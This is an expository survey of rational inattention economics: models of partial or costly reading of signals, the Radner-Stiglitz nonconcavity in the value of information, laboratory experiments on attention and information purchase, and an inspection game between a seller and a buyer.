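*Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) finds that the standard cost of information leaves something out when a person is uncertain about her options as well as her circumstances. Suppose an insurance policy covers one of two risks and she faces one of the two, with all combinations equally likely, and she should buy the policy if they match. From a recommendation to buy, she learns that the risks match but not which risk it is. The standard cost counts only the information in the recommendation, although somebody had to study both the policy and her circumstances to produce it. The proposed cost adds a term for the link between the two risks that the recommendation reveals.

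Researchers are also trying to measure $\lambda$ outside the laboratory. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (November 2026) keeps the entropy cost but lets its multiplier $\lambda$ vary with observable characteristics of the person and the setting, down to zero for people who see everything. A low $\lambda$ might mean that the information is well organized and easy to interpret, in which case the designer of a form or a price list has some control over it.

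## Reading all, part or none of a signal

In rational inattention, the decider designs her own signal. Someone given a finished report usually has fewer options, and which ones she has depends on the model of processing. At one extreme, she leaves the report on the offer unread, rejects the offer, and misses every good one. At the other, she reads the whole report, which is worth 4 before costs. Economists model partial processing, which is everything in between, in four ways: she may read the whole report but only some of the time, get a blurred impression of it, read some items and skip others, or choose any garbling of it.

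### Reading everything, some of the time

Suppose she reads the report with probability $e$, learning everything in it, and otherwise acts on her prior. The report is then worth $4e$ to her. Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, uses this model for the audience of an advertiser or a news outlet and calls $e$ attention effort. It can represent the time a consumer spends in front of the television, or the number of articles a voter picks at random from a newspaper and reads properly.

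If effort costs a constant amount $k$ per unit, her net gain is $(4-k)e$. She reads for certain when $k$ is below 4 and never reads when it is above 4. She chooses partial reading only if the cost rises faster than the effort, perhaps because she gives up her least valuable time first. Suppose the cost is $4e^2$. The first tenth of effort then costs 0.04 and the last tenth costs 0.76. Her net gain, $4e - 4e^2$, is greatest at $e = 0.5$, where the benefit is 2 and the cost is 1. Reading for certain would cost 4, which equals the value of the report.

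This reader either learns the state or learns nothing. Her belief stays at 0.4 half the time, and otherwise it goes to 1 (20% of the time) or 0 (30%). She accepts half of the good offers and none of the bad ones. Her only mistakes are good offers she rejects, because rejecting is her default when she has not read the report. If her prior had been 0.6, a report that revealed the state would again have been worth 4 and she would have read it just as often, but her default would have been to accept, so her mistakes would have been accepting bad offers.

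Effort also depends on how good the report is. If reading the report is worth $V$ and reading it with probability $e$ lowers her payoff by $4e^2$, her best choice is $e = V/8$. She reads a report worth 4 half the time and one worth 2 a quarter of the time, so halving the report's worth cuts her expected benefit, before subtracting effort, from 2 to 0.5. Dall'Ara calls this a complementarity between information and attention, but says it may hold only locally, since a reader can also be overloaded.

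In his model, people also differ in what they get by turning the offer down. Suppose reading costs 3, rejecting pays $r$ instead of 0, and a person expects $-2$ from accepting unread. The report is worth $4 - 0.4r$ to her when $r$ is above $-2$ and $6 + 0.6r$ when $r$ is below $-2$. She therefore reads if $r$ is between $-5$ and 2.5. Below that range she accepts without reading, and above it she rejects without reading.

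### A blurred impression

Now suppose she always looks at the report but takes in only a vague sense of whether it is favourable. Her impression is right with probability $q$, whether the offer is good or bad. An impression with $q = 0.5$ is no better than a coin toss, and $q = 0.8$ gives her what the careless assistant gave her. If she accepts on a favourable impression, she expects

$$10 \times 0.4q - 10 \times 0.6(1-q) = 10q - 6$$

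She can always reject the offer, so the impression is worth $10q - 6$ if $q$ is above 0.6 and nothing otherwise. When $q$ is below 0.6, a favourable impression raises her belief, but not past one half, so she rejects the offer as she would have done without looking.

At $q = 0.8$ she misses one good offer in five and accepts one bad offer in five. Both mistakes become more common as her impression weakens, until at $q = 0.6$ she falls back on her default and misses every good offer.

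The flat stretch makes her demand for precision jump. Suppose precision costs $m(q - 0.5)^2$, so a coin toss is free and each further increase in precision costs more than the last. If she buys any precision, the best level (for $m$ of at least 10) is $q = 0.5 + 5/m$, which gives her a net gain of $25/m - 1$, positive only when $m$ is below 25. As $m$ falls past 25, she goes from paying no attention to buying an impression that is right 70% of the time, and she never buys one that is right, say, 65% of the time.

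### Why a little information is often worthless

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that this pattern extends beyond choices between two actions. Their theorem gives conditions under which information that comes in adjustable amounts $x$ has a marginal value of zero at $x = 0$, where there is no information. Unless the information is useless at every amount, its value must then rise at an increasing rate somewhere, which they called a nonconcavity in the value of information. By contrast, economists usually expect each extra unit of a good to be worth less than the last.

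The argument is short. When $x$ rises slightly from zero, the decider's expected payoff can change for two reasons. She may adjust her action after each signal, but her old action $a_0$ was already the best one at her prior, so small adjustments gain her almost nothing. The probabilities of the signals also change. But she takes the same action after every signal when $x = 0$, so it makes no difference to her which signal arrives:

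$$V'(0) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, u(a_0,\theta) \sum_s \left.\frac{d\sigma_x(s \mid \theta)}{dx}\right|_{x=0} = 0$$

The inner sum is zero because the probabilities of all the signals add up to one in each state, so any increases and decreases cancel.

A weak impression is worth nothing when there are only two actions, but it has a small value when actions are finely graded. Suppose someone must name a number between 0 and 1 and loses the square of its distance from a state that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An impression that is right with probability $0.5 + x$ is worth $x^2$ to her. An impression with $x = 0.1$ is therefore worth 0.01, while complete information, with $x = 0.5$, is worth 0.25, which is 25 times as much.

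*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee 2001, published in 2002) examines how much the theorem depends on its two conditions. The first is that the best action changes continuously as information begins to arrive. This fails when the decider is indifferent at her prior. If the offer had been good with probability 0.5, the impression would have been worth $10q - 5$, so any $q$ above 0.5 would have had positive value. The second condition is that the probabilities of the signals change smoothly with $x$.

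Those two conditions still allow an exception when a signal is rare but decisive. In one of Chade and Schlee's examples, a small amount of information means a small chance of a signal that settles the matter. Reading the whole report with probability $e$ works the same way, and its value, $4e$, rises at a constant rate from the start because even a little effort gives some chance of complete knowledge. So whether a little reading is worthless depends on whether it always brings a little knowledge or occasionally brings a lot.

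The number of independent observations is another natural measure of information. Averaging $n$ noisy measurements of a quantity is equivalent to taking a single measurement, with the same noise as one of them, of $\sqrt{n}$ times the quantity. The square root rises steeply near zero, so even a small sample separates the states quickly and the theorem's smoothness condition fails. Chade and Schlee find this reasonable for a consumer learning about a product's quality. It suits a firm that learns about demand by changing its price less well, because the effect on sales is then proportional to the price change, and the firm learns almost nothing from a small first change. The square root doesn't guarantee diminishing returns either. Chade and Schlee give a simple problem with quadratic payoffs in which each further observation is worth more than the one before.

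Changing the units of reading does not solve the nonconcavity problem. Rescaling hours can make the value curve look concave, but it also rescales the cost curve. Chade and Schlee show that when the first hour has a positive marginal cost and no marginal value, no rescaling makes the reader's net gain single-peaked.

They conclude that the nonconcavity arises "only by severely constraining the set of information structures" from which the decider can choose, yet is hard to rule out in any fairly general model. Later writers have sometimes cited only the second point and called the result extremely robust. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, define a measure of how fast the information structure departs from no information. If that rate is zero, the first small amount of information has no marginal value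 for any decider, whatever her payoffs. If the rate is positive, it has value in at least one decision problem.

Increasing returns also mean that two signals that are worthless alone can be valuable together. A single assistant who is wrong two times in five is no use to the decider. If two such assistants answer independently and both say "yes", her belief reaches 0.6. She accepts only in that case, and the pair is worth 0.48.

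Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023) infer from this, in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, that promising people free information can lead them to buy more of their own, because the bought and free information together may change a decision that neither would change alone. In their experiment, subjects guess whether a jar is mostly red or mostly blue, and each ball they draw matches the jar's main colour 60% of the time. A subject who has seen three red balls and one blue, with no free draws to come, puts the chance of a red jar at 9/13. One or two more draws cannot reverse her guess, so she should buy at least three or none. Another subject has seen two red balls and knows that two free draws will follow. Her belief is also 9/13, but buying a single draw could now change her final guess. Subjects did buy more in the second situation. The promise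 of free information should reduce buying only for someone who starts out exactly indifferent between the two colours.

### Reading some of the items

When a report has separate items, the reader can read one and skip another. Reading only item A is worth 3. It passes half the time, and the offer is then good with probability 0.8, so accepting brings 6 on average. Reading only item B is worth nothing. It passes 80% of the time, but the offer is then good with probability only 0.5, so accepting is no better than rejecting. Reading both is worth 4.

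The value of an item therefore depends on what else she has read. B adds nothing if she reads it alone and 1 if she has already read A. If A has passed, B is worth 2, because it lets her avoid the one offer in five that is bad.

Suppose reading each item costs $c$. When $c$ is below 2, her best plan is to read A, reject if it fails, and go on to B if it passes. She always reads A and reads B half the time, so her net gain is $4 - 1.5c$. When $c$ is between 2 and 3, she does better to read only A and accept if it passes, for a net gain of $3 - c$. Above 3, she reads nothing. Starting with B would give her the same information but cost $1.8c$, because she would have to go on to A 80% of the time.

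At a cost between 2 and 3, her belief that the offer is good is 0 if A fails and 0.8 if it passes. She accepts every good offer and the one in six bad offers in which only B fails. By contrast, the reader who opens the report half the time turns down good offers but never accepts a bad one.

### Choosing any garbling

The most flexible reader can absorb any garbling of the report, meaning any version that is no more informative than the original. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022) models the reader's choice this way, so the information someone provides sets an upper limit on what she can learn. When the report reveals the state, this limit does not bind, and she makes the same choice as a rationally inattentive decision-maker.

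The limit starts to matter when the source is less informative. If only the lenient assistant's answer is available, her belief cannot go above 2/3. At $\lambda = 10$, the entropy cost of processing the whole answer exceeds its benefit. Her best plan is to act on a "yes" a little over half the time and otherwise reject. Her belief is 2/3 when she accepts and 0.27 when she rejects, and she accepts 32% of offers instead of 28%. Her net gain is 0.37, compared with 0.40 when she can choose from the full report.

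This freedom also removes the nonconcavity. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount of information by the average distance between prior and posterior beliefs, for example by the reduction in entropy. If the decider gets the most useful signal of each amount, the value of information has no increasing returns, and even a small amount is worth something. In the offer example, an impression that is right 60% of the time reduces entropy by 0.019 and is worth nothing. The best signal that reduces entropy by the same amount is worth about 0.4, because it usually leaves her belief almost unchanged but occasionally gives her good reason to accept. As the amount of information shrinks towards zero, these signals to accept become rarer, but each still raises her belief to about 0.6.

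Whitmeyer also considers the reverse case, in which the reader gets the least useful signal for each amount of information. Small amounts of information are then worthless again at almost every prior. So the nonconcavity depends on how much control the reader has over which part of the content she takes in.

The four kinds of partial processing lead to different beliefs and different errors in the offer example:

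| What she does | Possible beliefs | Good offers accepted | Bad offers accepted | Worth before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads nothing | 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Reads everything | 0, 1 | 100% | 0% | 4 |
| Reads everything half the time | 0, 0.4, 1 | 50% | 0% | 2 |
| Gets an impression right 80% of the time | 0.14, 0.73 | 80% | 20% | 2 |
| Reads item A only | 0, 0.8 | 100% | 17% | 3 |
| Picks the best garbling at λ = 10 | 0.27, 0.73 | 52% | 13% | 1.31 |

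An observer who saw only that she turned down a good offer could not tell which kind of reader she was. The observer could learn more from the mix of mistakes she made over many offers. If she accepted every good offer and some bad ones, for example, she could not be someone who simply leaves reports unopened.

### Partial readers who know it and partial readers who don't

All these readers know how much of the signal they have left unread. One who reads only item A and sees it pass believes that the offer is good with probability 0.8, because she allows for what B might show. Suppose another reader also stops at A but treats it as the whole report. Her belief that the offer is good is 1 when A passes and 0 when it fails. Each happens half the time, so her beliefs average 0.5 instead of the prior, 0.4.

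At the original stakes, her mistake lowers her payoff only slightly. She accepts when A passes, which is the right choice if she stops there. But because she is certain, she sees no reason to go on to B, and if items cost 1 each she ends up with 2 instead of 2.5.

The mistake does more harm if the loss from a bad offer rises to 60. A reader who knows that she has seen only A would reject even after a pass, since $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 60 = -4$. The overconfident reader accepts half of all offers, so she loses an average of 2 per offer received, plus the cost of reading. She would have done better not to read the report. This does not contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that the reader correctly judges what she has learned.

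People who watch a partial reader can make the same mistake about her. Vaccari (2024), in *Belief patterns with information processing*, studies readers who choose between superficial and precise scrutiny. In his example, two people must bet on whether a claim is true, and each wins 1 for a correct guess. The believer starts out 70% sure that the claim is true, and the doubter 30%. Both receive the same evidence in two parts. The first part is free and points the right way 60% of the time. The second costs 0.1 to examine and points the right way 80% of the time.

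Suppose the first part of the signal favours the claim and the second part goes against it. The first part is free, and it raises the believer's belief to 0.78 and the doubter's to 0.39. The believer would pay only about 0.02 to see the second part, because it could barely improve her bet, so she stops. The doubter would pay up to 0.19, so she looks, and her belief drops to 0.14. Although both were given the same signal, the believer's belief has risen and the doubter's has fallen, leaving them further apart. If the believer had looked, her belief would have been 0.47 and she would have changed her bet.

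An observer who assumes that both of them took in everything would think the believer has confirmation bias, because she became surer of the claim even though the evidence as a whole went against it. If both parts had favoured the claim, she would still have stopped at 0.78, and the same observer, expecting 0.93, would have accused her of underreacting. If the free part had gone against the claim, the believer would have paid for a closer look and the doubter would have stopped. Each of them examines unwelcome evidence more carefully than welcome evidence, which psychologists have recorded as a separate bias.

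Everyone in the model behaves rationally. The believer's possible final beliefs still average to 0.7, her prior, but she expects to end up favouring the claim 80% of the time, compared with 62% if she always examined both parts. In Vaccari's model, this kind of polarization occurs only if the costly part is more informative than the free part, the two parts point in opposite directions, and only one of the two people thinks the costly part is worth processing. He shows that it happens at most half the time. His model therefore shows that such patterns can arise without bias, but not that bias never causes them. To find out whether bias was the cause, a researcher would have to know what each person had read.

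### What the reader pays for

Models of costly processing also differ in what the reader pays for. In Dall'Ara's classification, she may pay for what she learns about the state, for what she learns about the message, or for exposure to the message, whatever it contains.

Lipnowski and colleagues use a cost of learning about the state, which they think suits the processing of available data, as when an analyst works through figures to find out how a firm is doing. They contrast it with the cost in Alexander Bloedel and Ilya Segal's *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, which is a cost of finding out which message the sender sent and suits the deciphering of direct communication. UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* explains Bloedel and Segal's model with a shopping website, where consumers choose how long to look at a page and in what order. In Dall'Ara's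 model, the cost is for exposure. His example is someone who searches her news feed for current affairs and learns nothing for her effort, because the feed contains only friends' updates and advertisements.

Padding the report shows how much these answers differ. Add ten yes-or-no details that have nothing to do with the offer, each as likely to be yes as no. Or instead add ten paragraphs of boilerplate that are identical in every report. The reader takes in all of it, and the report is still worth 4. Suppose she pays 1 per unit of entropy if she pays for learning, and 0.5 per item or paragraph if she pays for exposure:

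| What she pays for | Original report | With ten irrelevant details | With ten paragraphs of boilerplate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the state | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Learning the message | 1.19 | 8.12 | 1.19 |
| Exposure | 1 | 6 | 6 |

If she pays for what she learns about the offer, padding makes no difference. If she pays for learning the message, random details add 6.93 to the cost and make full reading too costly, but boilerplate adds nothing because she already knows what it will be. Even the original report costs more on this basis, since she pays to learn which item failed as well as whether one did. Only the exposure cost makes boilerplate a burden, because it is charged by the paragraph. In Dall'Ara's model, the cost of effort does not depend on what the sender provides, so padding has no effect unless the modeller raises the cost for longer documents.

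A selective reader can avoid much of this. If she pays for learning the message but can choose any garbling of it, she can choose to learn just whether both items passed, which costs her 0.67 however many irrelevant details surround them. Under the entropy formula, she can ignore the padding at no cost, as if she knew in advance where to look. If she pays for exposure, she can skip the padding only if she can find the two relevant lines. With a table of contents she pays 1, but if she has to go through all twelve lines she pays 6, and she would rather reject the offer unread.

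Being able to process only part of a message doesn't help when the message is itself unreliable. The careless assistant's answer removes only 0.186 units of uncertainty about the offer, but a listener starts with 0.686 units of uncertainty about which word she will hear. The answer is worth 2 to the decider. At $\lambda = 10$, a decider who pays for learning about the offer takes in the whole answer, because it costs her 1.86. If she pays to make out the word, the whole answer costs 6.86. Even processing it only some of the time isn't worthwhile, so she ignores the assistant.

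## Experiments on people who pay to learn alone

Someone who turns down a good offer may never have obtained the report on it, may have obtained it but not taken it in, or may have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Her choice looks the same in every case. Experimenters can narrow the possibilities by controlling whether learning requires money or effort. Some sell subjects signals that take a second to read, so a subject who ends up uninformed has chosen not to buy. Others show all the information on the screen for free, so learning takes only the effort of working it out.

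### Deciding what to look up first

In *Costly Information Acquisition* (2006), Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues gave 129 Harvard students ten small investment games. Each game had a sure dollar and two risky projects, each of which paid either a prize or nothing. The students knew the prizes and the odds. They could pay a dollar to learn whether a project was a winner, and they could stop at any time and take the best winner they knew of. In one game, a long shot paid \$21 with probability 0.09 and a safer project paid \$10 with probability 0.76.

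The difficulty lies in choosing the order. John Gittins and Martin Weitzman solved this problem in 1979 by giving each project an index, $Z$. It is the sure payoff that would make her just willing to pay $c$ to investigate a project with prize $V$ and probability $p$. That requires $p(V - Z) = c$, so

$$Z = V - \frac{c}{p}$$

The index is 9.89 for the long shot and 8.68 for the safer project, so the best plan is to start with the long shot. It will probably fail, but she can then try the safer project. If she starts with the safer project and it succeeds, it is no longer worth paying another dollar for a 9% chance of gaining \$11 more.

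Gabaix and Laibson proposed a simpler rule, which they call directed cognition. The student treats each look as if it were her last before choosing, but takes into account that she can reject what she finds. With a sure dollar in hand, one look at the long shot seems to bring $0.09 \times 20 - 1 = 0.80$, and one look at the safer project $0.76 \times 9 - 1 = 5.84$, so she starts with the safer project.

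Directed cognition and the best plan differed on the first move in five of the ten games. In those games, 63% of first moves followed directed cognition and 34% followed the best plan. Almost half of the students did not follow the best plan from start to finish in any of the five games (47%), whereas only 16% never matched directed cognition. Students made a mistaken final choice in only 1.9% of games, so they almost always understood what they had paid to learn. The experiment therefore measures how people plan what information to acquire, because it made processing and updating so easy that students rarely got them wrong.

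This mistake cost the students little, however. In the game described above, starting with the long shot brings \$7.11 on average and starting with the safer project brings \$7.03. In the other four games where the rules disagree, the difference is between 2 and 10 cents. The experiment therefore shows that most students used the short-sighted order when it cost them almost nothing, but not what they would do if it cost them more.

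### Watching what people open

For a second experiment, Gabaix and colleagues used Mouselab, a program that records what people look at. They showed 388 Harvard undergraduates grids of eight rows and ten columns, with an amount of money in each box. The task resembled choosing among eight televisions with ten features each. Each student chose one row and received the sum of its ten amounts, some of which were negative. The first column was visible from the start, but students had to click on any other box to open it. The amounts varied most in the left-hand columns, so those boxes were the most informative.

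Searching used up time and nothing else. Each student played twelve games with time limits of 10 to 49 seconds, and in another part of the session she had 25 minutes to play as many games as she liked. Nobody can calculate the best way to search such a grid, because the calculation would have to track seventeen quantities at once. Gabaix and colleagues therefore compared the students' searches with the directed cognition model, which they adapted so that the searcher looks next wherever the expected benefit per box is highest.

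In the 25-minute part, the rule predicted well which grids students would study most. Across 160 grids, its predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the number of boxes students opened. For rules that stop at the first row that looks good enough, the correlation was about zero. When the estimated benefit of looking further fell by one standard deviation, students became more than twice as likely to stop.

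Students were less selective than directed cognition predicts. In games with a time limit, they opened at least two or three boxes even in the rows that looked worst, where directed cognition predicts at most one. In the 25-minute part, they opened 26 boxes per game. Directed cognition predicts about 16 if a student values her time at half a cent per second, which is what she could expect to earn from the session. Students also became more likely to stop as they opened more boxes, regardless of the remaining benefit, which suggests they used a rule of thumb for how long to spend on each grid. They would have earned more by opening fewer boxes per game and playing more games.

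When students opened a new box in a row, it was the most informative one remaining 91% of the time. This is weaker evidence that they were seeking the most informative box than it looks, because the informative boxes were on the left and people using Mouselab tend to work from left to right anyway.

The clicks show in detail what information a student acquired, but much less about how she processed it. Gabaix and colleagues let only one box stay open at a time, because otherwise a student could have opened many boxes quickly and studied them afterwards, and the clicks would no longer have shown where her attention was. But this meant she had to remember the earlier amounts, and the experiment found evidence that students' memories were imperfect. If a student chose a poor row after opening the right boxes, the clicks do not show whether she forgot an amount or added wrongly.

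### Paying too much for draws from a jar

Aycinena and colleagues also measured whether people buy the right number of draws in their jar experiment, where subjects guess a jar's main colour from draws that match it 60% of the time. The subjects were 72 students, mainly from a university in Guatemala, and 84 from Chapman University in California. In each of 24 rounds, the two colours were equally likely to be the main one. Subjects received four free draws and could buy up to five more, at a price per draw that varied randomly between 0 and 100 experimental dollars. A correct guess paid 1,000 and a wrong one 300, minus what they had spent. A third of the subjects saw the free draws before buying, a third saw them afterwards, and a third saw two before and two after.

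The table compares their purchases with those of a risk-neutral person who calculates correctly and faces the same prices:

| Free draws seen before buying | Free draws still to come | Should buy | Did buy | Average draws: best | Average draws: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 25% | 55% | 0.68 | 1.35 |
| One of each colour | 2 | 35% | 66% | 0.92 | 1.55 |
| Two of each colour | 0 | 68% | 75% | 1.32 | 1.73 |
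| Two of one colour | 2 | 15% | 54% | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| Three of one colour, one of the other | 0 | 4% | 35% | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Four of one colour | 0 | 3% | 21% | 0.14 | 0.56 |

The promise of free draws changed buying in the direction the theory predicted, raising it when the evidence leaned one way (the fourth and fifth rows) and lowering it when the evidence was balanced (the first three). Each of the 84 Chapman students later played all three versions. For 67 of them, the effect of the promise when the evidence leaned one way had the sign the theory predicted from the prices they had faced.

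The amounts are far too high. After three balls of one colour and one of the other, five more draws are worth about 30 experimental dollars in total, so a subject should buy only if each draw costs about 6 or less. Subjects bought in a third of such rounds. After four balls of the same colour, only five draws in a row of the other colour could change the best guess, yet one subject in five still bought. The promise led subjects to buy more, but the improvement in their guesses was not statistically significant. They were right 73% of the time with the promise and 71% without it.

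Processing can't explain the overbuying, because anyone can see what colour a ball is. After seeing all their draws, subjects guessed the majority colour at least 94% of the time, and Bayes' rule recommends that guess when the jar is equally likely to be either colour. This doesn't show that they updated correctly, because a subject can follow the majority without working out any probabilities. For example, after a 3–1 split she might think the leading colour is 55% likely, when the correct figure is 69%. She will still make the best guess, but she will think that a single further draw could change it, and she will pay for draws that are worthless to her. The experiment separates bad guesses from bad purchases, but it doesn't show whether the bad purchases came from mistaken beliefs or from something else, such as curiosity or a wish to avoid regret, which other researchers have proposed.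 Aycinena and colleagues rule out risk aversion, because at the level they measured in their subjects it barely changes what a draw is worth.

### Does attention rise with the stakes?

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) charged subjects nothing to process the signal and paid them for judging how many of 100 balls were red. There was no time limit, so anyone could count the balls, but very few did. Subjects couldn't leave early, because everyone had to stay until the last person finished. Each subject had the whole signal in front of her, so her errors came from not processing it or from misusing what she had processed.

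In a test of incentives, 52 subjects had to say whether 49 or 51 balls were red, with the two equally likely. A right answer earned a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning \$40, and each subject answered 50 questions at each level. Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest level to 75% at the highest. Some subjects did little better than guessing at any level, while others were almost always right even for a 5% chance. The experimenters paid each subject for only one of her 200 questions, so a right answer was worth about 1 cent on average at the lowest level and 19 cents at the highest.

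Adding an option also changed how closely people looked. In another of Dean and Neligh's experiments, 28 subjects chose between two options. The first gave a 50% chance of a \$20 prize however many red balls there were. The second gave a slightly lower chance with 49 red balls and a slightly higher one with 51. With 51, subjects chose the second option 28% of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, which always won with 49 red balls and never with 51, and the second option's share with 51 rose to 56%. This can happen if looking closely takes effort and people choose how much effort to make, but not if their attention is fixed. The sample was small, with seven people for each of four sets of payoffs, but the rise over the whole group was statistically significant.

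The rise in accuracy with the prize also counts against Sims's fixed-capacity model. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) showed that if capacity is fixed, no one should be able to do better on one problem by using the information she gathered for another. For the experiments they examined, this means that accuracy has to be the same at every stake. They applied the test to the ball-counting data and to four other tasks: an equation task by Dean and Neligh, a polygon task by Caplin and other colleagues, and two tasks by Ambuj Dewan and Neligh.

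| Task | Data | Chance of a prize for a right answer | Accuracy from low to high stakes | Fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are 49 or 51 of 100 balls red? | 52 people | 5% to 95% | 67% to 75% | Rejected |
| Are three or four of seven equations correct? | 55 people | 5% or 95% | 83% to 84% | Not rejected |
| Are there more 7-sided or 9-sided shapes? | 32,560 choices by online workers | 1% to 32% | 63% to 68% | Rejected |
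| How many dots are there, from 38 to 42? | 81 people | 1% to 100% | Up by about 24 points | Rejected |
| What is this angle, from 35 to 55 degrees? | The same 81 people | 1% to 100% | Up by about 2 points | Not rejected |

For dots and angles, the comparison is between the lowest and highest quarters of the stakes. Pooling people could not by itself have produced the rejections, because if nobody's accuracy changes with the stakes, average accuracy doesn't either.

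The contrast between dots and angles is the most informative result, because the same people faced the same prizes. A person who wants to be surer of the number of dots can count them again, but looking longer at an angle helps very little. The result for the equations has a simpler explanation, since subjects were already right 83% of the time at the lowest stake and had little room to improve. In the polygon task, accuracy responded less to the stakes in the harder versions, which also suggests that on some tasks accuracy has a limit that more effort cannot raise. Caplin and colleagues note that people might still do better on such tasks if the prizes were much larger than experimenters usually offer.

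So fixed capacity fails as a general account of attention, but it may still be a good approximation for judgments that people cannot check. A reader of company reports can usually go back and check, so she is more like the person counting dots.

### Does the entropy cost fit?

The entropy cost correctly predicts that attention rises with the stakes, but it predicts much too fast a rise. It implies that a prize nineteen times as large raises the odds of a right answer to the nineteenth power. Subjects were right 67% of the time when the reward was a 5% chance, so they should have made fewer than one mistake in 500,000 answers when it was a 95% chance, but they were wrong a quarter of the time.

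The average overstates the failure, because a group that mixes very attentive and very inattentive people will seem to respond more slowly to stakes than any one of them. Dean and Neligh therefore compared each person's accuracy across pairs of stakes. In 66 of 221 comparisons, the response was significantly slower than the entropy cost predicts, and in 8 it was significantly faster. Some questions may have been harder than others, which would also slow an individual's measured response, but Dean and Neligh think this effect is small with 100 balls on the screen.

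Their test of perceptual distance, with 23 subjects, produced the other clear failure of entropy costs. Subjects had to say whether more than 50 balls were red, when the actual number ranged from close to 50 to about ten away from it. Entropy costs imply equal accuracy at every distance from 50, but accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further away.

To repair both failures, Dean and Neligh added a charge for telling neighbouring numbers apart and replaced entropy with a more general measure of uncertainty. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 5*, reports estimates from the incentive and distance experiments combined. On the Akaike criterion, which penalizes extra parameters and is lower for better models, the entropy cost scores 1,681 and the repaired version, which has two more parameters, scores 397. Dean and Neligh (2023), in the journal version of *Experimental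 Tests of Rational Inattention*, likewise conclude that people adjust their attention to incentives, but that costs proportional to the fall in entropy do not describe how they adjust it.

### Did people use what they took in?

Caplin and Dean's first check, that no one should be able to gain by swapping one action for another, is the part of these experiments that tests updating. Dean and Neligh made the check harder to pass by varying the prior. They told 54 subjects that the number of red balls was 47 with probability 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.85, and otherwise 53, and paid \$10 for a right answer. Someone who ignores the prior will trust a vague impression of 53 even when 47 is far more likely, and so will often choose the worse answer. No subject failed the check significantly at a prior of 0.5, while 2% failed at 0.6 and 0.75, and 11% at 0.85.

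At a prior of 0.85, the group chose 47 on 91% of the questions where it was right and on about half of those where 53 was right. Overall, they were right about 85% of the time, which is what they would have scored by always answering 47 without looking at the screen. When they went against the odds, they were right only half the time. At a prior of 0.75, they were right two times in three when they went against the odds, and their overall score was 82%, so looking had helped them.

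With posterior-separable costs, as in the offer example, a subject whose belief reaches only, say, 0.7 starting from even odds should stop looking when the prior is 0.75 and always give the more likely answer. Dean and Neligh used each subject's choices at even odds to work out who should stop. Of those who should have stopped, 33% to 46% did, compared with 3% to 14% of those who should have kept looking. More than half of those who should have stopped therefore kept looking, which resembles the jar buyers' continued buying.

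We cannot tell from these data whether the fault at 0.85 lay in processing or in updating. A subject may have looked carelessly and then given too much weight to what she saw, or looked carefully and forgotten the prior. Dean's point that choices may reveal only a garbled version of what a person learned also applies here, because a subject who sees the balls well but sometimes answers at random produces the same data as one who sees them badly. The check also misses errors in belief that don't change the choice. At even odds, a subject who should be 75% sure but is 95% sure gives the same answer. Dean and Neligh chose not to ask subjects how sure they were, because people may not have direct access to the beliefs behind their choices or may find them hard to put into words.

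## What changes when other people are involved

The balls in these experiments had the same colours however closely anyone looked, but a seller can change what a report on his offer will show. If he expects buyers to skip the second page, he has less reason to repair the faults it would reveal. A setting is strategic when other people's behaviour depends on what they expect the decider to learn, which can happen in three ways.

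Someone may have written the signal and may react to how people read it, as the seller does. Other people may be learning too. An investor gains less from a company's annual report if many others have already read it and traded, because the share price has moved. *Relevant Decision Problems and Value of Information* (Yang, 2018) studies when a change in other players' behaviour makes a player's own information more valuable to her. Others may also be able to see whether the decider has learned, as when an insurer knows that a customer has taken a medical test.

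### A seller who can skimp

In the same offer example, the receiver knows that item A has passed, but whether B passes now depends on the seller. He can make it pass by repairing a real fault at cost $k$, and he earns $w > k$ if she accepts. She does not see whether he made the repair, but she can find out by reading B at a cost of $c < 5$. As before, she gains 10 from accepting a good offer and loses 10 from accepting a bad one.

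If B passes with probability $g$, her three sensible plans bring her:

- $20g - 10$ if she accepts without reading;
- $10g - c$ if she reads B and accepts only if it passes;
- 0 if she rejects without reading.

If the seller always made the repair, the buyer would accept without reading, and he would then do better to skip the repair and save $k$. If she always read B, he would always make the repair, and she would have no reason to keep reading, so neither pattern can last. In the equilibrium with the most sales, both mix. He makes the repair some of the time, and she reads some of the time and otherwise accepts without reading.

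She is willing to mix only if reading and accepting unread are equally good, so $10g - c = 20g - 10$, which gives

$$g = 1 - \frac{c}{10}$$

He is willing to mix only if the repair and the saving are equally good. With the repair he always sells and earns $w - k$. Without it he sells only when she does not read. If she reads with probability $r$, that brings him $(1-r)w$, and setting the two equal gives

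$$r = \frac{k}{w}$$

Her reading cost appears only in the formula for his behaviour, and his costs and earnings appear only in the formula for hers. By contrast, for a lone reader who faces a fixed 0.8 chance that B passes, reading B is worth 2, as before, so she reads it if her reading cost $c$ is below 2. The table sets $k = 1$ and $w = 4$. In its last row, the reading cost is above 5 and no equilibrium with sales exists.

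| Cost of reading B | Lone reader reads | Lone reader's payoff | In the game, B passes | In the game, receiver reads | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | 7 | 90% | 25% | 8 |
| 2 | Indifferent | 6 | 80% | 25% | 6 |
| 3 | Never | 6 | 70% | 25% | 4 |
| 4 | Never | 6 | 60% | 25% | 2 |
| 6 | Never | 6 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

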